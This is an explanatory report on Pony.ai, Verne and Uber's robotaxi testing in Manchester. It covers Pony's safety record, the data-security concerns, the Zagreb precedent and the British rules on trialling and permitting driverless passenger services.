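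Pony can build on earlier work as it adapts its software to Britain. It lists Singapore, where people also drive on the left, among the places where it works. Engineers can also mirror a simulated street fairly easily, although they would still have to replace Chinese signs with British ones. The software also needs to recognise zebra crossings, yellow box junctions and bus lanes that apply only at certain times, and to handle speed limits in miles per hour.

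A driver who waits for a perfectly safe gap at a busy roundabout may wait a very long time. At a mini-roundabout, cars can arrive from every direction at once, so that each has to give way to another. Human drivers resolve this when one waves another through or simply goes first. For Pony's software, this is the two-car problem with more cars.

Pony says it has cut the time it takes to enter a new city from six months to half a month. That is believable for a second or third Chinese city, where the traffic law is the same and the signs are similar, but it is a poor guide to how long the first British city will take. In its April release, Pony also mentions an overseas version of Gen-7 for local rules, roads and customers, but gives few details.

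Pony's positioning system still uses high-definition maps, although the company claims that end-to-end training could reduce its reliance on them and make expansion cheaper. Browning reported that the first job of Pony's cars in Manchester is to map the streets. That evidently still requires quite a lot of driving with a safety driver.

### Pony's record in China and California

Pony started carrying members of the public in Guangzhou in February 2018, with safety drivers. It now runs driverless paid services in China's four biggest cities. Its fleet grew from 270 robotaxis before the Gen-7 expansion to more than 1,400 by the end of March 2026 and 2,768 by the end of September. Pony aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year.

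In Guangzhou, Pony has joined two service areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly four fifths the size of Greater Manchester. It therefore has experience of running cars across a whole city region. In Shenzhen, its driverless cars also serve the airport.

By the end of March 2026, Pony's robotaxis had driven more than 65 million kilometres autonomously. Pony's definition of this figure includes distance covered with a safety driver on board, so the driverless distance must be smaller. The driverless distance matters most for a service without safety drivers.

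Even 65 million kilometres of driving is too little to show much about deaths. Roughly three people die on British roads for every billion kilometres that vehicles travel. At that rate, ordinary drivers would average about 0.2 deaths over the same distance as Pony's fleet, so a company could record no deaths by luck. Minor crashes are common enough for a useful comparison, but only if the company publishes crash data that outsiders can check.

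Pony's statements on safety don't quite agree. In its annual report, the company says its approach has already "demonstrated safety performance that significantly exceeds that of human drivers", but on the same page it says it believes the system is "poised to surpass" human drivers.

Insurance premiums are somewhat better evidence. Pony says in its third-quarter results that the premium for a Gen-7 car fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they have a reason to check the claims carefully. But the figures come from Pony, and a premium also depends on what the policy covers and how badly the insurer wants the business.

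Chinese regulators have made their own judgment by granting Pony permits. Each of the four cities has separate permits for cars with and without safety drivers, and for each type a company needs a permit first for testing, then for free public rides, and then for paid ones. Pony had all 24 permits by the end of 2025. According to Pony, the authorities consider accident rates and how often people intervene, among other things. A permit therefore means that officials were satisfied with these figures, but the public can't learn the figures from it.

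The most detailed official findings about a Pony crash concern one in Fremont, California, in October 2021, when a test car with nobody in the driving seat hit a central divider and a road sign. Nobody was hurt. California suspended Pony's permit for driverless testing, and in March 2022 Pony recalled the three cars that used that version of the software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal road safety regulator, traced the crash to a diagnostic check that had wrongly detected a fault and shut the driving system down.

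The Fremont crash is relevant to Pony's account of its backup systems because it shows that a safety check can itself raise a false alarm, which the car then has to handle. The software in that crash was much older than Gen-7. Gen-7's fallback modes should handle this situation, but it would take test results to show that they do.

In May 2022, California also withdrew Pony's permit to test with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor their driving records properly. This episode is the more relevant one to Manchester for now, since the tests there depend on safety drivers. It concerned the company's management rather than the quality of its software.

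Pony has also had trouble in China, where one of its robotaxis caught fire at a roadside in Beijing in May 2025, the same month as the Uber agreement. Nobody was hurt. Robotaxis can catch fire just as other cars can, and one fire is not enough to estimate how often this happens in a fleet of this size.

### Data, software and national security

A robotaxi with 14 cameras and four microphones records a great deal as it drives around a city, including faces, number plates and the outsides of sensitive buildings. These recordings are central to Pony's business because the company searches them for hard cases to train its software on.

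Sending the recordings from Manchester to engineers in China would help Pony improve the system, but it would also put images of British streets within reach of the Chinese authorities. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Keeping the recordings in Britain would reduce that risk but make them less useful to Pony. British data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to China without proper safeguards but doesn't ban them outright.

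Another worry is that whoever supplies the driving software also supplies its updates, and a malicious update could in principle stop a whole fleet at once or make it dangerous. Inspecting the software before the cars go into service wouldn't rule this out, because a later update could change it.

The United States has judged these risks unacceptable. In January 2025, its Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which communicate with outside networks. Starting with the 2027 model year, the rule bans the sale of new passenger vehicles with automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. It also bans certain communications hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The department argued that foreign governments could use such technology to collect sensitive data or interfere with cars remotely.

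The rule covers companies because of where they are based and who controls them, so it isn't a finding that Pony has misused anything. The concern is what a government might force the company to do later, so someone who trusts Pony's current management could support the rule.

Britain has been more relaxed, at least in letting Pony start testing in Manchester, though its armed forces have been warier. British newspapers reported in April 2025 that some military sites had restricted parking for electric cars with Chinese components, and the Ministry of Defence said it was working with other departments to understand and reduce the risks from vehicles.

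Britain already has a very large number of ordinary Chinese-made cars, many with cameras and internet connections, which is one argument against singling out robotaxis. A few test cars in Manchester add little to that. A large robotaxi fleet would be different because it would film the same streets all day, and nobody in the car could take the wheel if the software went wrong.

Pony argues in its annual report that because its remote assistants cannot drive the cars, a hacker who broke into the assistance system would have less to exploit. This design is a sensible protection against outsiders, but it doesn't address a harmful update from Pony itself. Pony also says that its development tools can run in private computing environments that comply with regulations. That would make local storage possible, but it isn't a commitment to keep recordings from Manchester in Britain. When Pony announced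 its London plans, it said it looked forward to working with local and national officials, who could ask for such a commitment.

American policy could also affect Pony's British cars through export controls. Pony warns investors that these might limit its access to advanced chips. The Gen-7 computer runs on four Nvidia chips, and its planned successor uses Nvidia chips too.

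## March to September 2026: the service in Zagreb and the plan for four more cities

Uber, Pony and Verne first worked together in Zagreb, so it is the closest precedent for Manchester. Within about six months, they went from road tests to charging fares, and then to carrying a few passengers with nobody in the driving seat, though the service is still very small.

### Why Verne changed its car and its driving system

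In 2024 Verne planned to put Mobileye's driving system in a two-seater of its own design. TechInsights' *Rimac Previews Verne Ride-Sharing Service* described that launch as a complete service rather than a concept. Verne opened in Zagreb in 2026 with its own app and fleet operation, but it replaced the planned car and driving system.

The obstacles to Verne's two-seater are partly legal. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, said in October 2026 that the regulations needed to put it on the road did not yet exist (Mrazović 2026, *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, for the Croatian news agency Hina). For now, even a car that drives with no one in the driving seat must have a steering wheel and pedals. Verne says it is still working on the two-seater, and EVwire heard in March that the car remained its end goal.

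The switch from Mobileye to Pony is harder to explain. Cindrić said Verne would not develop its own driving system because he expects all such systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future. Verne would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films. That is a reason to buy a system instead of building one, but it doesn't explain the switch, because Mobileye also sells one.

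Verne most likely chose Pony's system because it was ready in time. By early 2026 Pony was already running paid driverless taxis in China, and its system was available in a car with a driving seat, which Verne could use with a safety driver straight away. Verne had also made a public commitment, which its chief executive, Marko Pejković, mentioned at the launch: "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did" (Tech.eu, *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb*, 2026). If Verne thinks driving systems are interchangeable, it had little reason to wait for a particular one.

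In theory, Verne could then switch again if Pony raised its prices or a government restricted Chinese software, but it would probably need different cars, another round of tests and new approvals. Pony's heavy spending on research suggests that it disagrees with Cindrić.

### The public money behind the two-seater

The change of plan also raised the question of whether Verne would have to return public money. It had received €89.7 million from Croatia's EU-funded recovery plan, about half of the state aid the European Commission approved in 2023. The funded project ended on 30 August 2026, according to Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026). By then the authorities had accepted Verne's prototypes and tests, and Croatia had adopted rules on autonomous driving.

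They still had to assess whether Verne had met the remaining goals, which were to build cars adapted for disabled passengers, set up specialised infrastructure, and issue 50,000 free vouchers for disabled people to travel in fully autonomous cars. The number of vouchers is about ten times the number of rides the whole Zagreb service had provided by mid-October.

Pejković told Hina that Verne spent the public money only on the two-seater and that private investors paid for the service with Pony's system. He also said Verne was ready to return all the public money if necessary. Repayment would be a large expense for Verne, which has raised a little over €150 million privately.

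This matters for Manchester because Verne is the fleet operator there. Pejković said the company was about to start a much larger funding round to pay for expansion into other cities. Having to repay €89.7 million at the same time would make that harder.

### Uber's stake in Verne

In March, Uber did not disclose how much it planned to invest in Verne, according to Yahoo Finance's *A little-known Croatian startup is coming for the robotaxi market*. By October, Uber had invested. EVwire reported on 1 October that Mate Rimac had called Uber an investor and strategic partner, and on 5 October that Verne's chief executive had confirmed it. The following week, Pejković told Hina that Uber, Kia and a Saudi investment fund were existing investors and were ready to put in more. He did not say how much of Verne Uber owned.

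The investment gives Uber a stake in Verne, which is both its supplier and, through Verne's own app, a small competitor. Under the March agreement, published by Business Wire, Verne coordinates the deployment of Pony's cars across both apps and leads efforts to get regulatory approval in Europe. Uber therefore depends on Verne for cars and permits. The stake might give Uber some say in how Verne allocates the cars, though how much depends on the stake's size and the rights attached to it.

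### From road tests to an empty driving seat

The three companies announced their partnership on 26 March 2026, when Pony's cars were already on Zagreb's streets. They said only that the paid service would start "soon", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxis* (2026).

The Zagreb service started 13 days later, on 8 April. Members of the public could book and pay for rides through Verne's app, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). Pejković had already shared a receipt for a paid ride in late March, but Juurikas (2026), in *The first-ever paid robotaxi ride in Europe*, warned that the receipt might only have come from a test.

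Uber's customers could not order rides through its app until the evening of 19 August. The service on Uber's app started in the city centre, and the companies planned to widen the area gradually, according to Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*. This was Uber's first autonomous service in Europe, and each car had a licensed operator on board, as AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb* noted. Uber began offering similar supervised rides in London two weeks later.

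On 10 September, Pony and Verne began carrying passengers without a safety driver. According to Matanović's *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (2026), the cars ran under remote supervision between the airport and Verne's headquarters in Buzin, in the south of the city. The companies said they had all the approvals they needed in Croatia and would gradually extend the tests to the rest of Verne's service area (Internet Info Agency, *Pony.ai and Verne Launch Fully Driverless Robotaxi Passenger Trials in Croatia*, 2026).

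Accounts differ on who could take these rides. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers booked them through Uber, while EVwire wrote that they were invited. EVwire is almost certainly right, because Verne told Hina a month later that the driverless service was still in its test phase. Verne's employees were to use it first, and the public not until 2027.

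Verne has replaced the front passenger seat in the test cars with a large screen that shows the route and can play entertainment. A ride starts only once all the doors are closed and the passenger has fastened the seat belt. The car accounts for weather and road closures when choosing a route, and has a direct link to an operations centre in case something unexpected happens.

### The service in numbers

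All the main figures for Zagreb come from the companies. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Partners With Uber, Verne for Robotaxi Service in Croatia* (2026) gives the area and hours at the April launch. Popa gives the length of the driverless route, and Mrazović's report gives the rest.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Service area | About 90 square kilometres, including the airport | April 2026 |
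| Service hours | 7 am to 9 pm, every day | April 2026 |
| Rides | More than 5,000 | April to mid-October 2026 |
| Driverless test route | 22 km | September 2026 |
| Current top speed | 80 km/h (50 mph) | October 2026 |
| Planned driverless network | More than 100 km of routes | No date |
| Planned fleet | 30 cars | 2027 |

Five thousand rides over six months is about 27 a day, or roughly two an hour based on the April service hours. One or two busy taxi drivers could carry that many people. Daily rides probably grew over the period, since Uber's customers joined only in August. Even so, the service is far too small to noticeably affect Zagreb's traffic or its taxi drivers' incomes.

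The number of rides is also too small to show much about safety. If the average ride was 8 km long (a guess), the cars covered about 40,000 km with passengers on board. British drivers have roughly one police-recorded injury collision for every five million kilometres, so an ordinary driver would be very unlikely to hurt anyone over that distance. A system much worse than a human driver could also have completed the Zagreb rides without injuring anyone, especially as a safety driver was on board for nearly all of them.

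Croatian reporters have tried the driverless cars. Hina's team had a faultless ride from Buzin to the airport. The car obeyed the signals, handled junctions and never braked sharply. Pavić (2026), in *Iskušali smo robotaksi*, took the same trip a few days later and found it increasingly relaxing. These reports are good evidence that the cars can make the trip and that passengers may quickly get used to the empty driver's seat. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because each describes a single ride on a route the company chose.

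Pavić's ride lasted about 17 minutes, so he must have travelled only part of the 22 km test route. Covering all of it in that time would have required an average of 78 km/h, including stops, with a top speed of 80 km/h. The 22 km may well be the distance there and back. Buzin and the airport are both south of Zagreb's old centre, so this trip avoids the streets with the most trams and pedestrians.

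### "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service"

The Next Web's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) attributed the description in its title to Verne. Whether the description is true depends on how its terms are defined.

In March, the companies expected the service to become Europe's first commercial robotaxi service once they charged fares, according to TechYes. People in Zagreb have been able to pay for rides since 8 April, so the service is commercial in that sense, even if it loses money on every trip.

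The word "robotaxi" is harder to justify, because every car had a safety driver until September. The claim is reasonable if the word includes supervised cars. If it means only driverless cars, Zagreb had no commercial robotaxi in April and still had none in October, when the driverless rides were tests. bne IntelliNews' *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported that the public could pay for "driverless rides", but Verne didn't carry anyone without a safety driver until five months later.

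Other automated vehicles had carried paying passengers in Europe before. From 2023 until early 2025, the bus company Stagecoach ran self-driving buses between Fife and the edge of Edinburgh, charging ordinary fares and keeping a safety driver on board. But a bus follows a fixed route, which is easier than taking people anywhere they ask within 90 square kilometres. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was one obvious rival, but in April it was still aiming to start in London in the last quarter of the year.

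Pony and Verne have also described their September tests as Europe's first fully driverless passenger rides. The Chinese company WeRide made a similar claim in 2025 for a driverless minibus on a short route near Valence in France, so the Zagreb claim is safer if it refers only to taxis.

Being first helps the companies raise money and win over other cities. Verne and Pony have run a supervised taxi service for the public for six months and a driverless one only as a test, which is more useful for a passenger in Manchester to know than who was first.

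### The plan for more than 2,000 cars

In a joint statement in Movemnt in March, the partners spoke of expanding "over time, potentially" to other European cities and reaching thousands of cars in the next few years. On 14 August, Uber and Pony announced plans to collaborate on deploying more than 2,000 of Pony's robotaxis in Europe.

The August release lists Zagreb and four additional cities, five in total. Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion* (2026) counted four in total, probably by mistake. The four new cities were unnamed at the time (Yicai Global, 2026), and the companies promised details in phases, according to Awan's *Pony.ai and Uber expand robotaxi partnership across Europe* (2026).

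London and Manchester appear to be two of the four cities. Both projects became public about two months after the August agreement, and both involve Uber and the same version of Pony's system. Announcing them one at a time is also consistent with the promise to expand in phases. However, this is an inference from the timing, and starting tests in a city is a much smaller commitment than sending hundreds of cars there. Verne told Hina on 13 October that tests were already under way in some of the European cities where it planned to expand, but did not name them.

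The target of 2,000 cars is very ambitious, equal to nearly three quarters of Pony's robotaxi fleet at the end of September. If Zagreb gets the 30 cars that Verne expects in 2027, the other four cities would need almost 500 each to reach the target. Zagreb's fleet could grow later, but the partners have so far shown that they can run a service of a few dozen rides a day. A fleet of 500 needs far more charging points, cleaners, mechanics and remote assistants, and thousands of customers every day to keep the cars busy.

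Approval is another obstacle. Popa points out that the only EU-wide route for approving fully automated cars is limited to 1,500 cars a year. Otherwise, companies must get permission country by country, as Pony and Verne did in Croatia. The partners could still bring in 2,000 cars over two years within that limit. Cars for London or Manchester wouldn't count towards it because Britain is outside the EU, but Croatian or EU approval wouldn't allow them to operate there.

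The August agreement allows for other fleet owners, so Verne is not guaranteed to run all 2,000 cars. It does have the job of running the cars in Manchester, where its 2024 talks with Transport for Greater Manchester may have given it an early advantage.

### What Zagreb's pace suggests for Manchester

The two announcements in Zagreb came 13 days apart, but testing had begun before the first, so the launch took longer than it appeared to. If paid rides in Manchester also came 13 days after the news of the tests there, they would start by the end of October 2026, but the companies set no such target.

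The later gaps are more informative. The first driverless rides for invited passengers came five months after paid supervised rides began. Even if Verne opens the driverless service to everyone at the start of 2027, that will be almost nine months after the first paid rides. With a similar gap, people in Manchester would ride with a safety driver for most of a year before they could book a driverless car. The wait could be much longer, because Zagreb was an unusually favourable place to start.

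Verne is based in Zagreb, and its driverless test route starts at its offices, so its engineers and mechanics are always nearby. It had also worked with the Croatian authorities for years on a project whose goals included new rules for autonomous driving. In Manchester, Verne is a foreign company applying under rules that Britain wrote for all applicants. It may find the British system workable, but the speed of approval in Croatia is weak evidence for that.

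Cars in Croatia drive on the right, as in China, so Pony's system got no practice at driving on the left in Zagreb. Cindrić said that Verne had recorded every sign, crossing, cycle path and tram track in Zagreb, and none of that work carries over to another city, so Manchester needs a new map. Experience with trams should be more useful, since trams run in the street in both cities.

Greater Manchester is also much bigger than Zagreb, with about three million people compared with fewer than 800,000, and covers nearly 1,300 square kilometres. A service area of 90 square kilometres, like the original one in Zagreb, would cover most of the City of Manchester but only 7% of the city region. It could be useful for getting around the centre, but many journeys would start or end outside it. With a top speed of 50 mph, the cars would also be slow on the M60, the motorway around Manchester.

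The Zagreb figures cover April to October, so they include no winter. The service hours announced in April also ended at 9 pm. In Manchester, a service with those hours would miss people going home from pubs, concerts and late shifts. To carry them, the cars would have to drive in the dark, often in the rain, among pedestrians who have been drinking.

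## May 2026: British law on testing and on taxis without drivers

Pony, Verne and Uber needed no special permit to start testing in Manchester. Carrying passengers there without a safety driver would require several approvals, including the consent of at least one local council. The law on permits for such services took effect on 15 May 2026, five months before the tests became public.

### Testing without a permit

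A company can test any level of automation on any British road if it obeys the law. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* lists three main conditions: the car must be roadworthy, be insured, and have a driver who is "ready, able, and willing" to take control. The driver can be outside the car only if they can take over remotely. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the government body that approves new types of vehicle, also states in *Automated Vehicles Trialling* that a company needs no permit or approval for such a trial.

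Much of the rest of the code is advice, though a court may take it into account after a crash. Under the November 2023 version, companies should write a "safety case", which sets out the evidence that a trial is safe, and publish a shorter form of it. They should tell the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles before they start, and talk to the police and road authorities. Each car should record, at least ten times a second, its speed, steering and braking, and whether a person or the software is in control.

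Some of the advice addresses the failures in Tempe. Companies should check that safety drivers are paying attention, guard against fatigue and consider putting a second person in the car. The legal ban on watching a screen at the wheel still applies while the software drives. According to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the department revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, so the current wording may differ. Companies can also follow a British standard for trials with a safety driver on board. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) covers the safety case and day-to-day safety management.

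Local authorities cannot veto a trial. Transport for London (TfL) has no say in testing on London's roads, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), and Greater Manchester's councils are in the same position. The code encourages a council that thinks a trial is unsuitable to suggest an alternative.

Britain recommends much of what American investigators wanted Arizona to require after the Tempe crash, but doesn't check before tests begin that companies are following the recommendations. The argument for this approach is that a test car with an alert safety driver is no more dangerous than an ordinary car, and a permit would mostly add delay. That is reasonable as long as the safety driver is alert, which Uber failed to ensure in Tempe. California withdrew Pony's permit to test with safety drivers in 2022, a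 step Britain couldn't take because it doesn't issue testing permits.

### Who is liable in a crash

If one of Pony's cars hit a cyclist in Manchester during the current tests, the police could treat the crash as careless driving, because the safety driver is legally responsible for the car whether or not the software is steering. To claim compensation, the cyclist would have to show, as usual, that the driver or the company was at fault, and the compulsory motor insurance would normally pay. The company also has a duty to run the trial safely. If it had ignored the code's advice on fatigue, for example, the cyclist's lawyers could use that against it.

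In practice the safety driver may be the only one who faces criminal charges. In Arizona, prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes "when driving itself". An injured person would have to show that the car caused the crash, but not that anyone had been careless or what went wrong inside a neural network. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. This rule applies only to cars officially listed as able to drive themselves safely, so it doesn't cover cars that still depend on a safety driver.

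Passengers in a driverless taxi are not responsible for how it drives. If it stops on a yellow line during a pilot, the registered keeper may get the penalty notice, according to *Automated passenger service permits*, the government's guidance for local authorities.

### Two ways to carry passengers

The older way is to use the three licences that ordinary Uber cars need under private hire law, one each for the company that takes the booking, the car and the driver. A robotaxi can operate under these licences if a licensed driver sits at the wheel and stays responsible for the car. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and Wayve chose this route for London.

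The newer way is an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, which Parliament created in Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. While a company provides a service under this permit, in the areas and vehicles it names, taxi, private hire and bus licensing law doesn't apply to the car, so the car doesn't need a licensed driver.

An APS permit can also cover a car with a safety driver. In its consultation, the Department for Transport described three uses for the permit: a trial with a safety driver, a service using a car on the 2018 Act's list, and, later, a service using a car authorised under the full 2024 Act. In a trial, a safety driver carrying the public still needs a taxi or private hire driver's licence, which can come from any area.

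For a supervised service in Manchester, private hire licences look like the easier choice. Uber already works under them, and they don't require a council to consent specifically to automated driving. They also generally allow pre-booked trips across council boundaries if the same authority has licensed the operator, the car and the driver, which is why cars licensed in Wolverhampton are common in Manchester. The government warns that existing licensing may be "difficult and cumbersome" for automated services, but it has been in use for decades.

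Replacing the safety driver with software would therefore make council boundaries matter much more.

### Getting the car approved

*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes the approvals for a driverless pilot as "multi-layered". The car first needs the usual approval and registration. It then needs an exemption from rules written for cars with drivers, a place on the 2018 Act's list and, if it carries passengers, an APS permit.

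The exemption is called a vehicle special order. Among other rules, it has to set aside regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which forbids leaving a car unattended on a road unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. A driverless taxi would break this rule throughout every journey.

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses the driving system in three parts, according to *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, the guidance for applicants. It audits how the company develops and monitors the system. It examines the company's safety case, including results from tests of particular scenarios. Then it carries out its own spot checks in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The VCA also assesses cyber security and software updates, and how the operator manages the service, according to its *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Officials visit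 the operator's site before the cars go out.

If the car passes, the VCA issues the special order on behalf of the transport secretary, who also decides whether to put the car on the list. As conditions of the order, the company must report certain incidents within 24 hours of learning about them and tell the VCA about certain hardware or software changes before making them.

That last condition partly addresses the worry about harmful software updates from Pony. It would help with honest mistakes but would do less against a company that decided to hide a change, whether on its own or under government pressure. Applicants also have to say where their remote staff work and prove that they store data securely, so officials can ask Pony which information goes to China.

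Verne's two-seater would probably fail at the first step, because the government expects that cars with no driver's seat or manual controls are "unlikely to be approvable" under current rules, which nobody has yet adapted to such designs. In Britain, as in Croatia, Verne has to begin with a car that has a steering wheel.

### Getting the permit

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which also monitors lorry and bus operators, handles the permit application. At this stage, it assesses whether the company can run a passenger service rather than whether the car can drive. It looks at where the cars will go, what happens if one breaks down, how a disabled passenger gets in and out, and who responds if a passenger feels threatened.

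The applicant must also be "of good repute" and have enough money. DVSA may look at whether another authority, including one abroad, has suspended or withdrawn an applicant's permits. If Pony applied, DVSA would probably ask about the two permits it lost in California. Verne would have to explain its finances, including the Croatian public money it may have to repay. Neither problem would necessarily rule out a permit. The companies could also choose Uber as the applicant, but the permit holder remains responsible for work it hands to others.

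DVSA consults the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. In Greater Manchester these would probably include the police, the fire service, the councils that manage local roads and, if the cars used the motorways, National Highways. They have no veto, but DVSA can respond to their objections by adding conditions, delaying the permit or refusing it.

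If a service resembles a taxi or private hire service, DVSA cannot grant it a permit without the consent of every taxi and private hire licensing authority in whose area it would run.

#### Six weeks to answer

A council has six weeks to respond, starting on the day DVSA asks for its consent. If DVSA asked Manchester City Council on Monday 1 March 2027, the period would end on Sunday 11 April. If the council had not answered by then, or had refused without giving written reasons, the law would treat it as having consented.

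Six weeks is short for a council that needs to consult residents, get legal advice and find a slot on a committee's agenda. The deadline stops councils from blocking services by doing nothing, but a disorganised council could end up allowing a service it would have refused. The obvious remedy is to start talks before the formal request. These have no time limit, and the government encourages them.

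Once DVSA makes the formal request, the council can only say yes or no to the application as it stands, so it has to negotiate any changes in these talks beforehand. For example, it might accept 20 cars on the condition that they don't wait for passengers outside schools.

The Act sets no criteria for the decision and provides no specific right of appeal, so councils have a lot of freedom to refuse. They can consider local transport policy, parking, hours, charging points, the number of cars and how much they drive around empty. National agencies judge whether the car drives safely, so councils don't have to. A company could complain through the council's own procedures or, in principle, ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. The court would normally consider whether the council had acted reasonably and followed the proper process, and wouldn't decide for itself whether robotaxis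 are a good idea.

So the system punishes a council that does nothing, and gives one that has thought of a reason a great deal of power.

#### How long a permit lasts

An automated passenger services permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence, but the first permits will last only 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). A company can apply to renew between six and two months before its permit expires. If it applies in time and DVSA hasn't decided by the expiry date, the permit continues, up to the five-year limit.

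The renewal window for a 12-month permit therefore opens halfway through its term. The company would be asking for more time with about six months of results, and the service may have run at reduced capacity for the first few weeks while everyone got used to it.

A company that wants to add cars has to ask DVSA to vary the permit, and the council then gets another chance to refuse. A council could therefore accept 20 cars without committing to 200. The council has less power between those decisions. If the service goes badly, DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit after hearing the council's views, but it doesn't need its agreement.

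### An example: Piccadilly to MediaCity

Piccadilly station, the universities and the terminals at Manchester Airport are all in the City of Manchester, one of the ten districts of Greater Manchester. If Verne applied to run a small driverless service between them and carried passengers only inside the city boundary, it would need consent from one licensing authority, Manchester City Council.

If the service also ran to MediaCity in Salford, a few miles from Piccadilly, Verne would need consent from both Manchester and Salford City Council, which licenses taxis there. Each council would have its own six weeks to decide. If Manchester agreed but Salford refused with written reasons, DVSA could not grant the permit, though Verne could apply again for Manchester alone.

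Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company provides a service in an area "if (and only if)" it carries passengers there. A service that took passengers to MediaCity through Trafford, a third district, would need Trafford's consent too, even if nobody got in or out there. Driving empty cars through Trafford wouldn't require this consent, so Verne could keep its depot there and send the cars to Manchester without passengers, although it would still need any planning permission the depot required.

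The first driverless service in Greater Manchester is therefore likely to stay inside one district. The government doesn't expect pilots to cross boundaries anyway. But the border between Manchester and Salford follows the River Irwell along the edge of the city centre. People walk across it without noticing, so a taxi that had to stop there would seem odd to them.

A service covering all of Greater Manchester would need ten consents. If each council had a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten agreed would be about 35%. The 90% is invented, and neighbouring councils would talk to each other, which would probably make them more likely to give the same answer. The company could also leave out a council that refused, but its service would then not cover that area.

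#### Who licenses taxis, and what is left for TfGM

Greater Manchester's ten district councils have long licensed taxis and private hire vehicles there, and apparently still do, although national politicians have been reconsidering the system.

In December 2025, the House of Lords debated a devolution bill with a new power to set national standards for taxi licensing. TaxiPoint reported that peers from different parties wanted firmer national direction and discussed whether drivers should have to get their licences where they work. National standards would limit how much councils' rules could differ, but wouldn't by themselves take licensing away from the councils.

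The government has considered moving taxi licensing from district councils to the larger authorities that plan local transport, which here would mean the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, for which TfGM works. The move does not appear to have taken effect. If it does, the power over robotaxis should move too, because the 2024 Act gives it to whoever grants taxi and private hire licences. One authority would then decide for the whole city region, much as TfL does in London, where the Assembly's committee wants the power to grant permits as well.

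For now, TfGM has less power over a robotaxi service than its name suggests:

| Body | Its part in a driverless taxi service | Can it block the service? |
|---|---|---|
| VCA | Assesses the driving system and issues the special order | Yes |
| Transport secretary | Decides whether to list the car | Yes |
| DVSA | Decides on the permit | Yes |
| Each district council on the route | Gives or refuses consent as licensing authority | Yes |
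| Police and other emergency services | Advise DVSA | No |
| Traffic authorities | Advise DVSA | No |
| TfGM | Advises on transport and may contribute to the consultation | No |

TfGM can veto driverless buses because it controls bus services under a franchising scheme. It could refuse a driverless minibus from Piccadilly to MediaCity, but not a driverless taxi making the same trip.

TfGM's influence over taxis is informal. It knows where the traffic jams are, runs the trams the cars would have to avoid, and has been in contact with Verne since at least 2024. A council with a small licensing team and six weeks to decide would be sensible to ask its opinion.

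### How safe is safe enough?

For a pilot, the driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The 2024 Act sets nearly the same standard for the permanent scheme, along with the broader aim that self-driving vehicles should make Britain's roads safer.

A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. But the standard isn't a number, and turning it into one shows how hard it is to test.

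If careful drivers have half as many injury collisions as British drivers overall, and this is a guess, they have about one per ten million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence, from its crash record alone, that it was at least as safe, a robotaxi service would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without an injury collision. A pilot of 20 cars, each covering 200 km a day, would take about 20 years to drive that far. In an 18-month permit, it would cover a little over two million kilometres.

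A small pilot therefore can't prove that a car meets the standard, though it could reveal that a car falls far below it. To judge more precisely, the VCA has to rely on simulations, test tracks, less serious incidents and the company's records from other countries, though driving in Guangzhou may not be like driving in Manchester.

The government is still writing the detailed principles for the permanent system. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation proposed ten principles and closed on 9 September, according to Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026). An earlier request for evidence, on subjects including vehicle approval, enforcement and the investigation of incidents, closed in March. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* noted that the government had not yet published its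 response.

### What changes in 2027

The government plans to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. Authorisation will then replace the 2018 Act's list, and the law will divide responsibility between companies more clearly.

An "authorised self-driving entity" will be responsible for how the car drives, including after software updates. Where nobody sits in the driving seat, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The APS permit holder will look after the passengers. One company can fill more than one role.

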